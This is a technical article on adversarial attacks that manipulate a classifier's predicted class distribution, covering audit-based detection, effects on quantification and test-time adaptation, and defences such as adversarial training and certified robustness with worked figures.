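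The altered events still differed from ordinary ones in more complex ways. Bechtle and colleagues trained another network to distinguish the two. Removing the events it flagged reduced the fooling rate on the Higgs task to between 5 and 8 percent. They trained this detector on examples of the same attack, so it might do worse against a different one.

The attack preserved statistics of the inputs but was not required to preserve the class distribution. With two classes, an attack that changes 89 percent of predictions can preserve the class distribution only if the larger class has at most 55.5 percent of the predictions. If the classifier's predictions are less balanced than that, counting the predictions in each class could reveal an attack that the physicists' checks on the inputs would miss.

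### Auditing a sample against true labels

An operator can also measure the error rate directly by having people label a random sample of recent inputs and comparing their labels with the predictions. This works well for adversarial examples because people can still recognise an input after a small perturbation. The smaller the adversary's perturbation budget, the more confident the operator can be in the human labels.

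Suppose a classifier is normally wrong 5 percent of the time, and its operator audits 50 random predictions and raises an alarm if six or more are wrong.

| Actual error rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% (normal) | 4% |
| 14% | 72% |
| 20% | 95% |

An adversary who changes every prediction on a tenth of the traffic raises the error rate to about 14 percent, so one audit has a 72 percent chance of detecting the attack. This chance is the same whether or not the adversary preserves the class distribution.

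Labelling takes time and money, but the operator needs relatively few labels. Rabanser and colleagues found that they could estimate accuracy well by labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. They trained a second classifier to distinguish recent inputs from reference inputs, then labelled the ones it most confidently identified as recent. This finds harmful changes efficiently, but the error rate among these inputs can differ from the overall rate, so a random sample is still useful.

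Random samples work poorly when the important class is rare. In the earlier malware example, the adversary gets every malicious file through by changing 2 percent of predictions, so a random audit of 50 files has a 36 percent chance of finding no errors. But every file the detector flags is harmless, so checking just one of them would reveal an error. The operator should therefore sample separately from each predicted class.

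Sampling in this way can also distinguish the real pneumonia outbreak from the attack, even though the predicted counts are identical. More than 99 percent of flagged patients have pneumonia in the outbreak, compared with only about 1 in 60 in the attack, so doctors could almost certainly tell which had occurred by examining ten of them.

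## Damage to counts and to systems that learn from their own predictions

In the pneumonia example, a doctor needs to know whether each flagged patient is ill, but a health agency may only want to know how many people have pneumonia this week. Researchers call this second task quantification. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) defines it as estimating how common each class is, rather than classifying each input. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification* (2019) does this for opinions in texts. In such uses, the class distribution is the end product, so an adversary who controls it controls the result that people use.

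### Errors in the total

The simplest counting method is classify and count, which runs the classifier on every input and reports the share of predictions in each class. These shares can be correct even when some predictions are wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) illustrates. But they rarely cancel exactly. For example, a classifier might flag 80 percent of ill people (its true positive rate) and 20 percent of healthy people (its false positive rate). If half of all people are ill, it flags 50 percent, which is correct, but if 10 percent are ill, it flags 26 percent.

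The adjusted count, which *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) credits to Forman, removes this bias:

estimated share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the 26 percent above, this gives (0.26 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 10 percent. The library *QuaPy* (2021) estimates the two rates on held-out labelled inputs. The formula is the two-class case of black-box shift estimation, and an attack breaks both because the estimated rates no longer describe the altered inputs.

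The division also magnifies the adversary's effect. If 30 percent of people are ill, the classifier flags 38 percent and the adjusted count returns 30. If an adversary raises the flagged share by 6 percentage points, to 44 percent, the estimate becomes 40 percent, an error of 10 points. The same shift would cause an error of 6.7 points with true and false positive rates of 0.95 and 0.05, and 30 points with rates of 0.6 and 0.4. An adversary who can alter only a random tenth of the inputs could barely achieve this shift, because the classifier would otherwise call 62 percent of that tenth healthy, and flipping them all would raise the flagged share by 6.2 points.

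Under attack, the adjusted count can be less accurate than the raw one. If the true share is 30 percent and the adversary lowers the flagged share from 38 to 32 percent, the raw count is 2 points too high, but the adjusted count falls to 20 percent, 10 points too low.

An attack that preserves the usual class distribution does not affect either count while the true shares stay the same, but it does harm when they change. If the share of ill people rises from 30 to 50 percent, the classifier should flag 50 percent of people. An adversary who holds the flagged share at 38 percent hides the outbreak, and the adjusted count stays at 30 percent.

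False shares also distort any figure calculated from them. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, use quantification to check, for example, whether a bank that does not record race accepts loan applicants of different races at equal rates. Suppose the bank accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants, and one group makes up 30 percent of both the accepted and the rejected, so the bank accepts half of that group and half of everyone else. If an attack raises the group's estimated share of accepted applicants to 40 percent, its acceptance rate appears to be 57 percent, and everyone else's appears to be 46 percent.

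### Reweighting later predictions

Some systems also use estimated class shares to correct individual predictions. *EM with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) describes a classifier trained in one country and used in another where a disease is more common. If the disease causes the same symptoms in both countries, a patient with given symptoms is more likely to have it in the second. Prior correction accounts for this by multiplying each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescaling the results to add up to one.

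This is correct under label shift, but it does damage when the estimated shares are false. Suppose two classes were equally common in training, and an adversary makes the system estimate their current shares as 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows the effect on one unaltered input.

| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Old share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New share, as estimated | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| New share / old share | 1.8 | 0.2 |
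| Classifier's probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Corrected probability | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The predicted class flips, as it does for every input whose original probability for the first class was between 0.1 and 0.5. Confident predictions keep the same class. For example, a probability of 0.01 rises only to 0.08. The damage to other users therefore depends on how many of their inputs the classifier is unsure about.

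Vadillo and colleagues give this harm as a motive for their attack and mention methods that update the class shares after every prediction. The preprint of their paper does not test whether the attack causes this harm.

The amount of traffic the adversary needs depends on how the system estimates the shares. If it uses raw counts, the adversary must control a random 80 percent of the traffic to move the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9. With a tenth of the traffic, they can raise it only to 0.55, which gives the input in the table a corrected probability of 0.23.

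A more refined estimate can be easier to move. Alexandari and colleagues study an expectation-maximisation procedure that Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002:

1. Take the training shares as the first estimate.
2. Apply prior correction to every recent input, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until it stops changing.

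Suppose the classifier gives every input a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2 for the first class, and normally gives each to half of the inputs. If an adversary raises the share of inputs at 0.8 to 74 percent, the estimate rises from 50 percent to 64, then 73, then 78, and eventually settles at 90. The adjusted count gives the same result, since (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 is 0.9. To reach 90 percent, the adversary now needs 48 percent of the traffic instead of 80.

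The procedure assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 80 percent of the inputs given a probability of 0.8 for a class belong to it. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so Alexandari and colleagues first adjust the probabilities on held-out data. In their tests on digits, photographs and eye scans, this combination did better than methods based on a confusion matrix. Calibrating on ordinary inputs does not make the probabilities right for altered ones, but attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, as DeepFool does, would distort this estimate less than they distort a raw count. This is because, if the classes have equal shares of the training data, an input with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 has almost no influence on the estimate, whereas a raw count assigns it entirely to the first class.

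### Updating after every input

Class shares can also change continually, as they do for flu over the seasons. In *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, Wu, Guo and colleagues update the correction after every input. They use the inverse of the confusion matrix to convert each prediction into an estimate of the class shares. With true and false positive rates of 0.8 and 0.2, a prediction of the first class counts as 4/3 of an input in that class and −1/3 of an input in the other. Real shares can't be negative or exceed 1, but these estimates are right on average under label shift. The simplest algorithm averages them over all past inputs, and a variant uses only the last 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Another algorithm, which was the most accurate on average, adjusts the correction step by step to reduce the estimated error.

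A shorter window is easier for an adversary to corrupt. Moving the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9 requires changing 24 percent of the predictions in the window, which is 24 predictions out of 100 but 2,400 out of 10,000. However, the attack no longer affects the 100-prediction window after 100 ordinary inputs. An average over the whole history is hard to move once the system has made many predictions, but it never fully recovers from an attack.

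Wu, Guo and colleagues always compute these estimates from the original classifier's predictions. A system that counts its corrected predictions instead can keep a false estimate after the attack stops. Suppose the original classifier's probabilities for the first class are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on ordinary inputs, and an attack has moved the estimated share of that class to 0.9. The system now assigns every input with a probability above 0.1 to the first class. That is 90 percent of ordinary inputs, so counting the corrected predictions gives 0.9 again. If the classifier is more confident, so that most probabilities are near 0 or 1, the estimate drifts back towards the true share.

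### Attacks on models that adapt during use

The closest direct evidence comes from test-time adaptation, in which a model updates some of its parameters using the unlabelled inputs it receives. This helps when conditions change, such as when fog appears in camera images, but one user's inputs can then affect the predictions for another user's inputs.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked models that process 200 images at a time. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from their inputs and divide by a standard deviation. A conventional network uses a mean and standard deviation from training, but these models recalculate both from each batch, so a few strange images change how the network processes all the others. The adversary knew the model's parameters, could see the rest of the batch and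 could submit any valid image. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded by noise, blur or weather, ten malicious images made the model assign one chosen, unaltered photograph to a wrong class picked by the adversary in 93 to 99 percent of trials.

In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023), the adversary had much less information. It had no access to the target model and built most of its malicious inputs on a substitute network. In the most dramatic result, it used no substitute and reduced one model's accuracy from 76.2 to 41.8 percent with ten images containing added random noise. The model received these images consecutively, and they corrupted a running average of its normalisation values. A different model, which uses an adaptation method called TENT, lost between 2.9 and 11.6 points in a mixed stream with 20 percent malicious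 inputs.

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier tests overstated the danger. Their adversary knows the original model but not its current parameters, and sees only its own inputs. Under these limits, a version of Wu, Jia and colleagues' attack raised TENT's error only from 19.7 to 26.0 percent. A new attack raised it to 73.9 percent, compared with 43.8 percent for a model that does not adapt. TENT updates its parameters to make predictions more confident, and the new attack gives it images on which the model spreads its probability over all the wrong classes, which causes large updates in the wrong direction. The conditions still favored the attacker in other ways, since half of all inputs were malicious and each pixel could change by 0.3 of its full range, nearly ten times the usual 8/255.

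The table shows the error on unaltered inputs. CIFAR-10-C is a degraded version of CIFAR-10.

| Study | Model and data | Malicious inputs | Error before and after | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Jia and colleagues | Recalculated normalisation, CIFAR-10-C | 20% of each batch | 10.7% to 28.0% | Batch statistics |
| Wu, Jia and colleagues | Recalculated normalisation, ImageNet-C | 10% of each batch | 47.8% to 79.0% | Batch statistics |
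| Cong and colleagues | Running normalisation average, CIFAR-100 | 10 in a row | 23.8% to 58.2% | Normalisation values |
| Su and colleagues | TENT, CIFAR-10-C | 50% | 19.7% to 73.9% | Misdirected parameter updates |
| Su and colleagues | ROID, CIFAR-10-C | 50% | 16.4% to between 17.0% and 19.1% | Several attacks, little effect |

None of these attacks worked by giving the model a false estimate of the class shares. They show that malicious inputs can harm predictions for other users, but not how well an attack on prior correction would work. ROID is the closest case, because its designers, Marsden, Döbler and Yang, list prior correction among its components, but Su and colleagues did not try to make it learn a chosen class distribution.

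Class shares play an indirect part. Su and colleagues warn that malicious inputs concentrated in one class can make a model predict that class for everything, but the attack they expected to have this effect left TENT's error at 18.6 percent, slightly lower than without an attack. Some adaptation methods also give less weight to inputs from over-represented classes. To avoid this lower weighting, Su and colleagues sent each class to a different wrong class, much like attack A in the opening example. This raised the error of EATA, one such method, from 18.0 to 45.2 percent. The attack succeeded mainly because it also kept the internal features of altered images close to those of ordinary ones, rather than because it balanced the classes. Without that constraint, EATA's error was only 20.2 percent.

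Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* that attacks that push one class into another also make the target class conspicuously frequent. In their setting, the corrupted model causes the change in class distribution rather than resulting from it.

### Remedies and their costs

An operator can limit how far the estimated class shares may move. If the estimate in the worked example had to stay between 0.3 and 0.7, the unaltered input's corrected probability would be 0.37 and its class would not flip. But if the first class really does rise to 90 percent, the input's class should flip, and the limit prevents it.

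Delaying updates gives the operator time to check them, but leaves predictions out of date at the start of a real outbreak. A gradual form of delay moves each parameter only 0.1 percent of the way toward its new value at every update, so a sudden change takes about 700 updates to have half its effect. Su and colleagues tested this together with other protections, starting from a simple model that, like TENT, learns by making its predictions more confident. The table shows the error on unaltered inputs under their two attacks.

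| Protection | Class-balanced attack | High-uncertainty attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Ignore inputs with uncertain predictions | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Also require agreement between modified copies of each image | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Also update gradually | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Randomly restore original parameters, with no other protection | 29.7% | 50.7% |

Most of the improvement came before the gradual updates, so these results are only weak evidence that updating slowly helps by itself. Each protection also has drawbacks. Ignoring uncertain inputs discards some that could help the model adapt to new conditions, using modified copies requires more computation, and gradual updating requires a second copy of the model.

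Damage to a model's parameters can also fade. The model with the running normalisation average processed 500 malicious inputs and then 500 ordinary ones, and its accuracy on blurred images recovered to 66.2 percent. When the ordinary inputs came first, its accuracy ended at 44.4 percent. An operator who detects an attack can restore a saved version of the parameters or class shares instead of waiting for the model to recover.

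The trusted labels that people give a random sample of inputs for an audit can also be used to correct the false estimate of the class shares. If the true shares are equal, a sample of 50 should contain about 25 inputs from each class, so it would almost certainly expose an estimate of 0.9 as false. Distinguishing a share of 0.55 from 0.5 takes 400 labels or more. Waiting for labels delays the update. Labels also don't help if the adversary floods the system with genuine inputs of one class, because they will correctly show that the class has become more common.

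If the system always uses the original classifier as a fixed reference for estimating class shares, errors in its corrected predictions can't feed back into later estimates. But the adversary can still fool the original classifier, so the estimates can be wrong during an attack.

A reference also helps models that update their parameters. ROID continually mixes its parameters with those of the original model, which may explain part of its resistance on CIFAR-10-C. It was less resistant on ImageNet-C, where attacks concentrated in a short period raised its error from 50.4 to as much as 59.8 percent. Wu, Jia and colleagues instead mixed the normalisation values, taking 60 percent from training and 40 percent from the current batch. Accuracy on degraded images began to fall only when the training values had more weight than this. The mixture, combined with using only training values in some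 of the last layers, roughly halved the success of targeted attacks on a standard network, although attacks with more malicious images could still succeed. *MedBN* (2024) replaces the batch mean with a median, which a minority of extreme values cannot move as far.

Cong and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the malicious images. The resulting model no longer lost accuracy when it received them, but it was less accurate to begin with, and each pass through the training data took about 13 times as long.

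## What the test says about robustness, and how to limit the attack

Researchers usually summarise a classifier's resistance to adversarial examples in one number, its robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly when an adversary may change each one by up to ε. They estimate it with an attack such as AutoAttack, so the estimate can be too high if the attack misses changes that would cause errors.

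Robust accuracy limits how far an adversary can shift the class distribution. If 60 percent of inputs keep their correct class under every allowed change, the adversary can change at most 40 percent of predictions, and so can shift the distribution by at most 40 percentage points in total variation. But robust accuracy does not show which wrong classes the other inputs can reach, or which classes those inputs come from.

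### Two models with equal robust accuracy

Suppose two image classifiers sort pictures into four equally common classes: *cat*, *dog*, *car* and *truck*. Both classify every unaltered picture correctly and have a robust accuracy of 60 percent in every class. In the first model, an adversary can push the vulnerable pictures into any class. In the second, the adversary can only switch them between *cat* and *dog* or between *car* and *truck*.

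| | First model: any wrong class | Second model: similar class only |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Highest possible fooling rate | 40% | 40% |
| Possible share of *cat* | 15% to 55% | 15% to 35% |
| Possible share of *cat* and *dog* together | 30% to 70% | 50% |
| Largest shift in the class distribution | 30 points | 20 points |
| Random targets the adversary can produce | 6.4% | 0% |

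Each class starts with a quarter of the predictions, and the attack cannot change 60 percent of those, so each class keeps at least 15 percent of all predictions. In the first model, *cat* can gain 10 percentage points from each of the other three classes, but in the second it can gain 10 points only from *dog*.

Which model is safer depends on the use. The second model's totals are completely reliable for counting animals and vehicles, but neither model is reliable for counting cats. The second model gives no extra protection against an adversary who wants to preserve the normal class distribution. This adversary can change 40 percent of either model's predictions by exchanging equal numbers of cats and dogs, and of cars and trucks.

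### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the trainer attacks the current batch of inputs, often with several steps of projected gradient descent, then adjusts the network to reduce its loss on the altered versions. The goal is to find the network parameters θ that

minimise the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

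The attack in this formula searches for any change that raises the loss, regardless of which wrong class results. Adversarial training therefore reduces reach overall, but by different amounts for different classes.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust models on RobustBench as of July 2026. All four models in its table use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds a step after training. No model on RobustBench was newer than 2024, so stronger unlisted models may exist.

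| Dataset and budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Predictions AutoAttack can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 18% to 25% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 8% to 13% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 30% to 55% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 17% to 38% |

The last column follows from the other two. Its lower figure counts the correct predictions that the attack makes wrong. The upper figure adds every image the model misclassifies without the attack, because the attack may be able to change those predictions too.

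Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Where Bunzel could compare robust models with conventionally trained ones of the same architecture, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark.

### Differences between classes

A model's robust accuracy can be far lower for some classes than for others. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, using AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

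| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Average robust accuracy | Robust accuracy in the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 84.0% | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| TRADES, a common variant | 81.5% | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| RSLAD, which copies a robust teacher network | 82.9% | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 83.0% | 50.3% | 31.0% |

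On CIFAR-100, the weakest classes did even worse relative to the average. Standard adversarial training gave an average robust accuracy of 21.8 percent, but only 2.3 percent in the worst tenth of the classes. Zhao and colleagues' method raised these figures to 25.4 and 5.6 percent.

Zhao and colleagues' method changes the training labels. A soft label gives most of the probability to the correct class and spreads the rest over the others. In a first experiment, they compared giving every correct class a probability of 0.8 with giving hard classes 0.95 and easy ones 0.65. Under projected gradient descent, the second scheme raised accuracy on the two hardest classes from 24.2 to 30.2 percent and from 30.9 to 39.1 percent, while average accuracy barely changed. The full method takes its soft labels from a robust teacher network and keeps sharpening them for whichever classes have above-average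 error.

These results set limits on each class's share of the predictions. Each class contains a tenth of the test images, so after standard adversarial training, the worst class keeps at least 1.7 percent of predictions against an adversary no stronger than AutoAttack. The new method raises this minimum to 3.1 percent, which makes the class harder to remove from the predictions. But protecting a weak class does little to stop an adversary from inflating its share. Its maximum share falls only from about 55 to 53 percent, because that limit depends on how many images of the other nine classes the adversary can move into it.

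The same classes tend to be weak in different models. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, scored each class in 22 RobustBench models without running attacks. For each image, they used the correct class's lead over the other classes to calculate a lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter the prediction, then averaged these bounds within each class. Among 17 CIFAR-10 models, *cat* scored lowest in 13 and *dog* in the other four, while *automobile* scored highest in ten. In one model, *automobile* scored 0.652 and *cat* 0.218. Two of the five ImageNet models had a class that scored 0.000.

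With 1,000 images per class, Shah and colleagues' error bound is 0.069 for each score. The scores for *cat* and *dog* differ by less than that in 12 of the 17 models, so it is often unclear which of the two is weaker. It is much clearer that both tend to be weaker than vehicles, probably because cats and dogs look alike. If so, many of the remaining errors are probably cats mistaken for dogs or dogs for cats, as in the second invented model. The scores cannot confirm this, because they do not measure which class an image is mistaken for.

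Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally, but their data support this only for the absolute gap between the best and worst classes. The Gini coefficient they report, which measures inequality relative to the average, tends to fall as robustness rises. On ImageNet, it was 0.454 for the lowest-scoring model and 0.299 for the highest.

### Guaranteed limits on class shares

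Limits based on AutoAttack could fail against a better attack. Certified robustness uses a proof that no allowed change can alter a given prediction, so its limits hold against every attack within the budget.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that the classifier normally assigns to class i, and let cᵢ be the fraction of those inputs with such a proof. Whatever the adversary does, class i keeps at least cᵢpᵢ of all predictions. The other classes keep their own certified inputs, so class i can have at most what is left:

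cᵢpᵢ ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1 − Σ cⱼpⱼ, where the sum runs over every class j except i

Suppose ten classes are equally common and 70 percent of each is certified. Every class then keeps at least 7 percent of all predictions (0.7 × 10 percent). The other nine classes keep at least 63 percent, so no class can exceed 37 percent. By the same reasoning, any five classes together must have between 35 and 65 percent.

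An average certified share gives less information. If nine classes are 75 percent certified and the tenth is only 25 percent certified, the average is still 70 percent, but the adversary can now reduce the tenth class to 2.5 percent of predictions.

The limits are tighter when the adversary controls only part of the traffic. If 70 percent of each of ten equal classes is certified and the adversary controls a random tenth of the traffic, each class must receive between 9.7 and 12.7 percent of the traffic. Without certification, the range would be 9 to 19 percent.

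An operator can also use these limits to interpret a change in the predictions. If a class that should stay between 7 and 37 percent reaches 45 percent over many inputs, an attack within the budget can't fully explain it. Either the mix of inputs has changed or the adversary has exceeded the budget. But a share inside the limits doesn't rule out an attack, since the adversary may be preserving the normal class distribution.

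Published figures usually give certified accuracy, which counts only predictions that are both correct and certified. Wrong predictions can also be certified, and the adversary can't change those either, so using certified accuracy for cᵢ makes the limits wider than necessary. Because the tester estimates cᵢ from a sample, a lower confidence bound is safer to use than the measured share.

### Certificates from limited sensitivity

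One way to get certificates is to build a network whose class scores cannot change quickly as the input changes. Suppose the difference between any two class scores changes by at most K times the ℓ2 size of the change to the input. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant. If the predicted class's score is higher than class j's by d, then class j's score cannot become the higher of the two unless the ℓ2 size of the input change is larger than d/K.

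Each input therefore has a separate safe radius against every wrong class. The usual certificate uses only the smallest radius, but the others also help limit the class distribution. For example, a cat picture might have a radius of 0.1 against *dog* and 0.8 against *truck*. With a budget of 0.5, the usual certificate guarantees nothing, but the full set of radii proves that the picture cannot be classified as a truck. A tester who keeps all the radii can find which classes each input might reach, then apply the earlier condition on target distributions to get limits that hold for every attack.

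It is hard to keep K small without making the network inaccurate. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a bound for the whole network, but this bound can be far larger than the true value. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid much of this gap by using layers based on orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some features by one position, which also preserves length. They trained versions with up to two billion parameters.

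This approach reduces reach overall, because the same K applies to every pair of classes. The leads still differ between pairs, so similar classes usually remain easier to exchange.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify the robustness of a classifier whose own sensitivity is unknown. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common class. A small change to the input only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can only slightly change each class's share of the predictions.

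If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, and p is more than one half, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The certifier estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies. It uses a cautious lower estimate, but each certificate still has a small chance of being wrong. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 copies and allows a 0.1 percent chance of error.

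Raising σ adds noise, which makes larger radii possible but hides details the classifier needs. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the cautious estimate of p is about 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 gave 86.6 percent accuracy without an attack but certified no images at a radius of 1. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 48.0 percent, and 19.3 percent of images were correct and certified at that radius.

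Sun and colleagues used a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The final certificate covers only the radius within which both the class and the chosen σ are guaranteed not to change. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 45.3 percent of images at a radius of 0.5 and 6.7 percent at a radius of 2. On ImageNet, it did better than an earlier adaptive method at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than both. Choosing σ for each image raised the average certification time from 14 to 23 seconds.

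The next table compares smoothing at a single noise level with the largest LipNeXt models.

| Dataset | Method | ℓ2 budget | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for a larger radius | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
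| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 74.4% | 52.4% |

Smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images than LipNeXt, but it relies on a large pretrained image generator to remove the noise and must classify thousands of noisy copies of each image. LipNeXt's certificates need no random sampling.

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best adversarially trained model has a robust accuracy of 87.3 percent, compared with 57.0 percent certified by smoothing. An uncertified image isn't necessarily vulnerable, since a prediction can be stable without a proof. The budgets in the table are also small. The usual ℓ∞ budget allows each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 8/255, which can amount to an ℓ2 change of about 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, Sun and colleagues' method certifies only 8.8 percent of images, so it guarantees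 little against attacks with that budget.

Smoothing also reduces reach overall, since an attack cannot move a certified input to any other class. But with many classes, it only weakly limits how much a single class can grow. Suppose 64.4 percent of the images in each of 1,000 equally common ImageNet classes are certified. If an attack could move every uncertified image to one class, that class could still grow from 0.1 to 35.7 percent of predictions. Certificates against particular wrong classes would be especially useful here, because many uncertified images probably cannot be moved to most of the 999 other classes.

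### Defences against particular class changes

Other defences use the pattern of changes from one class to another. In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues train a second network to infer an input's true class from the label the classifier gives it under attack. For each input, this network produces a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the true class is j when the classifier's label is i. The table runs in the opposite direction to the adversary's transition matrix.

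To correct a prediction, the system multiplies the classifier's probabilities by the table. Suppose the classifier gives an altered cat picture a probability of 0.3 for *cat* and 0.7 for *dog*, and the second network produces this table:

| Classifier's label | True class *cat* | True class *dog* |
|---|---|---|
| *cat* | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| *dog* | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The corrected probability of *cat* is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69, so the system predicts the right class.

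A single table for all inputs would fail against an adversary who chooses targets at random. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the adversary spreads the inputs from each class evenly across the other nine. An altered input labelled *dog* is then equally likely to have come from any of the other nine classes, so the best guess is right one time in nine. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by making the table depend on the input, so that the second network can use traces of the original class or of the attack.

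This defence reduces reach only for the class changes it has learned to reverse. An adversary who knows about the second network can attack both networks together, so Zhou and colleagues train them jointly on new adversarial examples and report higher accuracy under attack than earlier defences. A tester should still measure reach on the corrected predictions, because those determine the class distribution.

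*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) addresses class changes during training instead. It penalises the spectral norm of the confusion matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector, and reports better robustness in the worst class. The penalty may also make it harder to inflate one class, because it discourages errors from gathering there, although this is an inference from the mathematics and not a measured result. For example, suppose a matrix contains only the errors, and each of ten classes has a 30 percent error rate. If each class sends all its errors to one other class, and no two classes send them to the same one, the spectral norm is 0.3. If nine classes send all their errors to the tenth, the norm is 0.9.

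Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier method, Balance Adversarial Training, which is meant to even out how often attacks lead to each wrong class. If it works, an ordinary untargeted attack will change the class distribution less, so an operator who monitors class frequencies may be less likely to notice the attack. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the method's robust accuracy in the worst class was 20.7 percent, below that of TRADES.

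### What to report

A report on a class-distribution test should contain enough detail for a reader to repeat the test and to separate the classifier's limits from those of the attack:

- **Budget:** the norm and every value of ε tested, with evidence of how noticeable the largest changes are.
- **Attack:** the implementation, loss, number of steps, step size and restarts, and what the adversary knows about the classifier and its defences.
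- **Matrix R:** the number of inputs of each class that can reach each other class, at every budget. The full reachable set of each input should accompany it.
- **Attainable range for each class:** the lowest and highest possible shares, and the same for any group of classes that matters to users. Ranges from an attack may be too narrow, while ranges from certificates may be too wide. Giving both shows how much is still uncertain.
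- **Achieved distribution:** the result on new inputs, next to the target and the class distribution without an attack. The normal distribution should be one of the targets. Vadillo and colleagues point out that an adversary could also vary the distribution over time to avoid detection, so one target is not enough.
- **Fooling rate:** the overall rate, the rate in each class, and the highest rate that the reachable sets and the target allow.
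- **Sample size:** the number of inputs per class used to plan the attack and the number used to check it, with standard errors. The report should also say whether the classifier saw any of these inputs during training.
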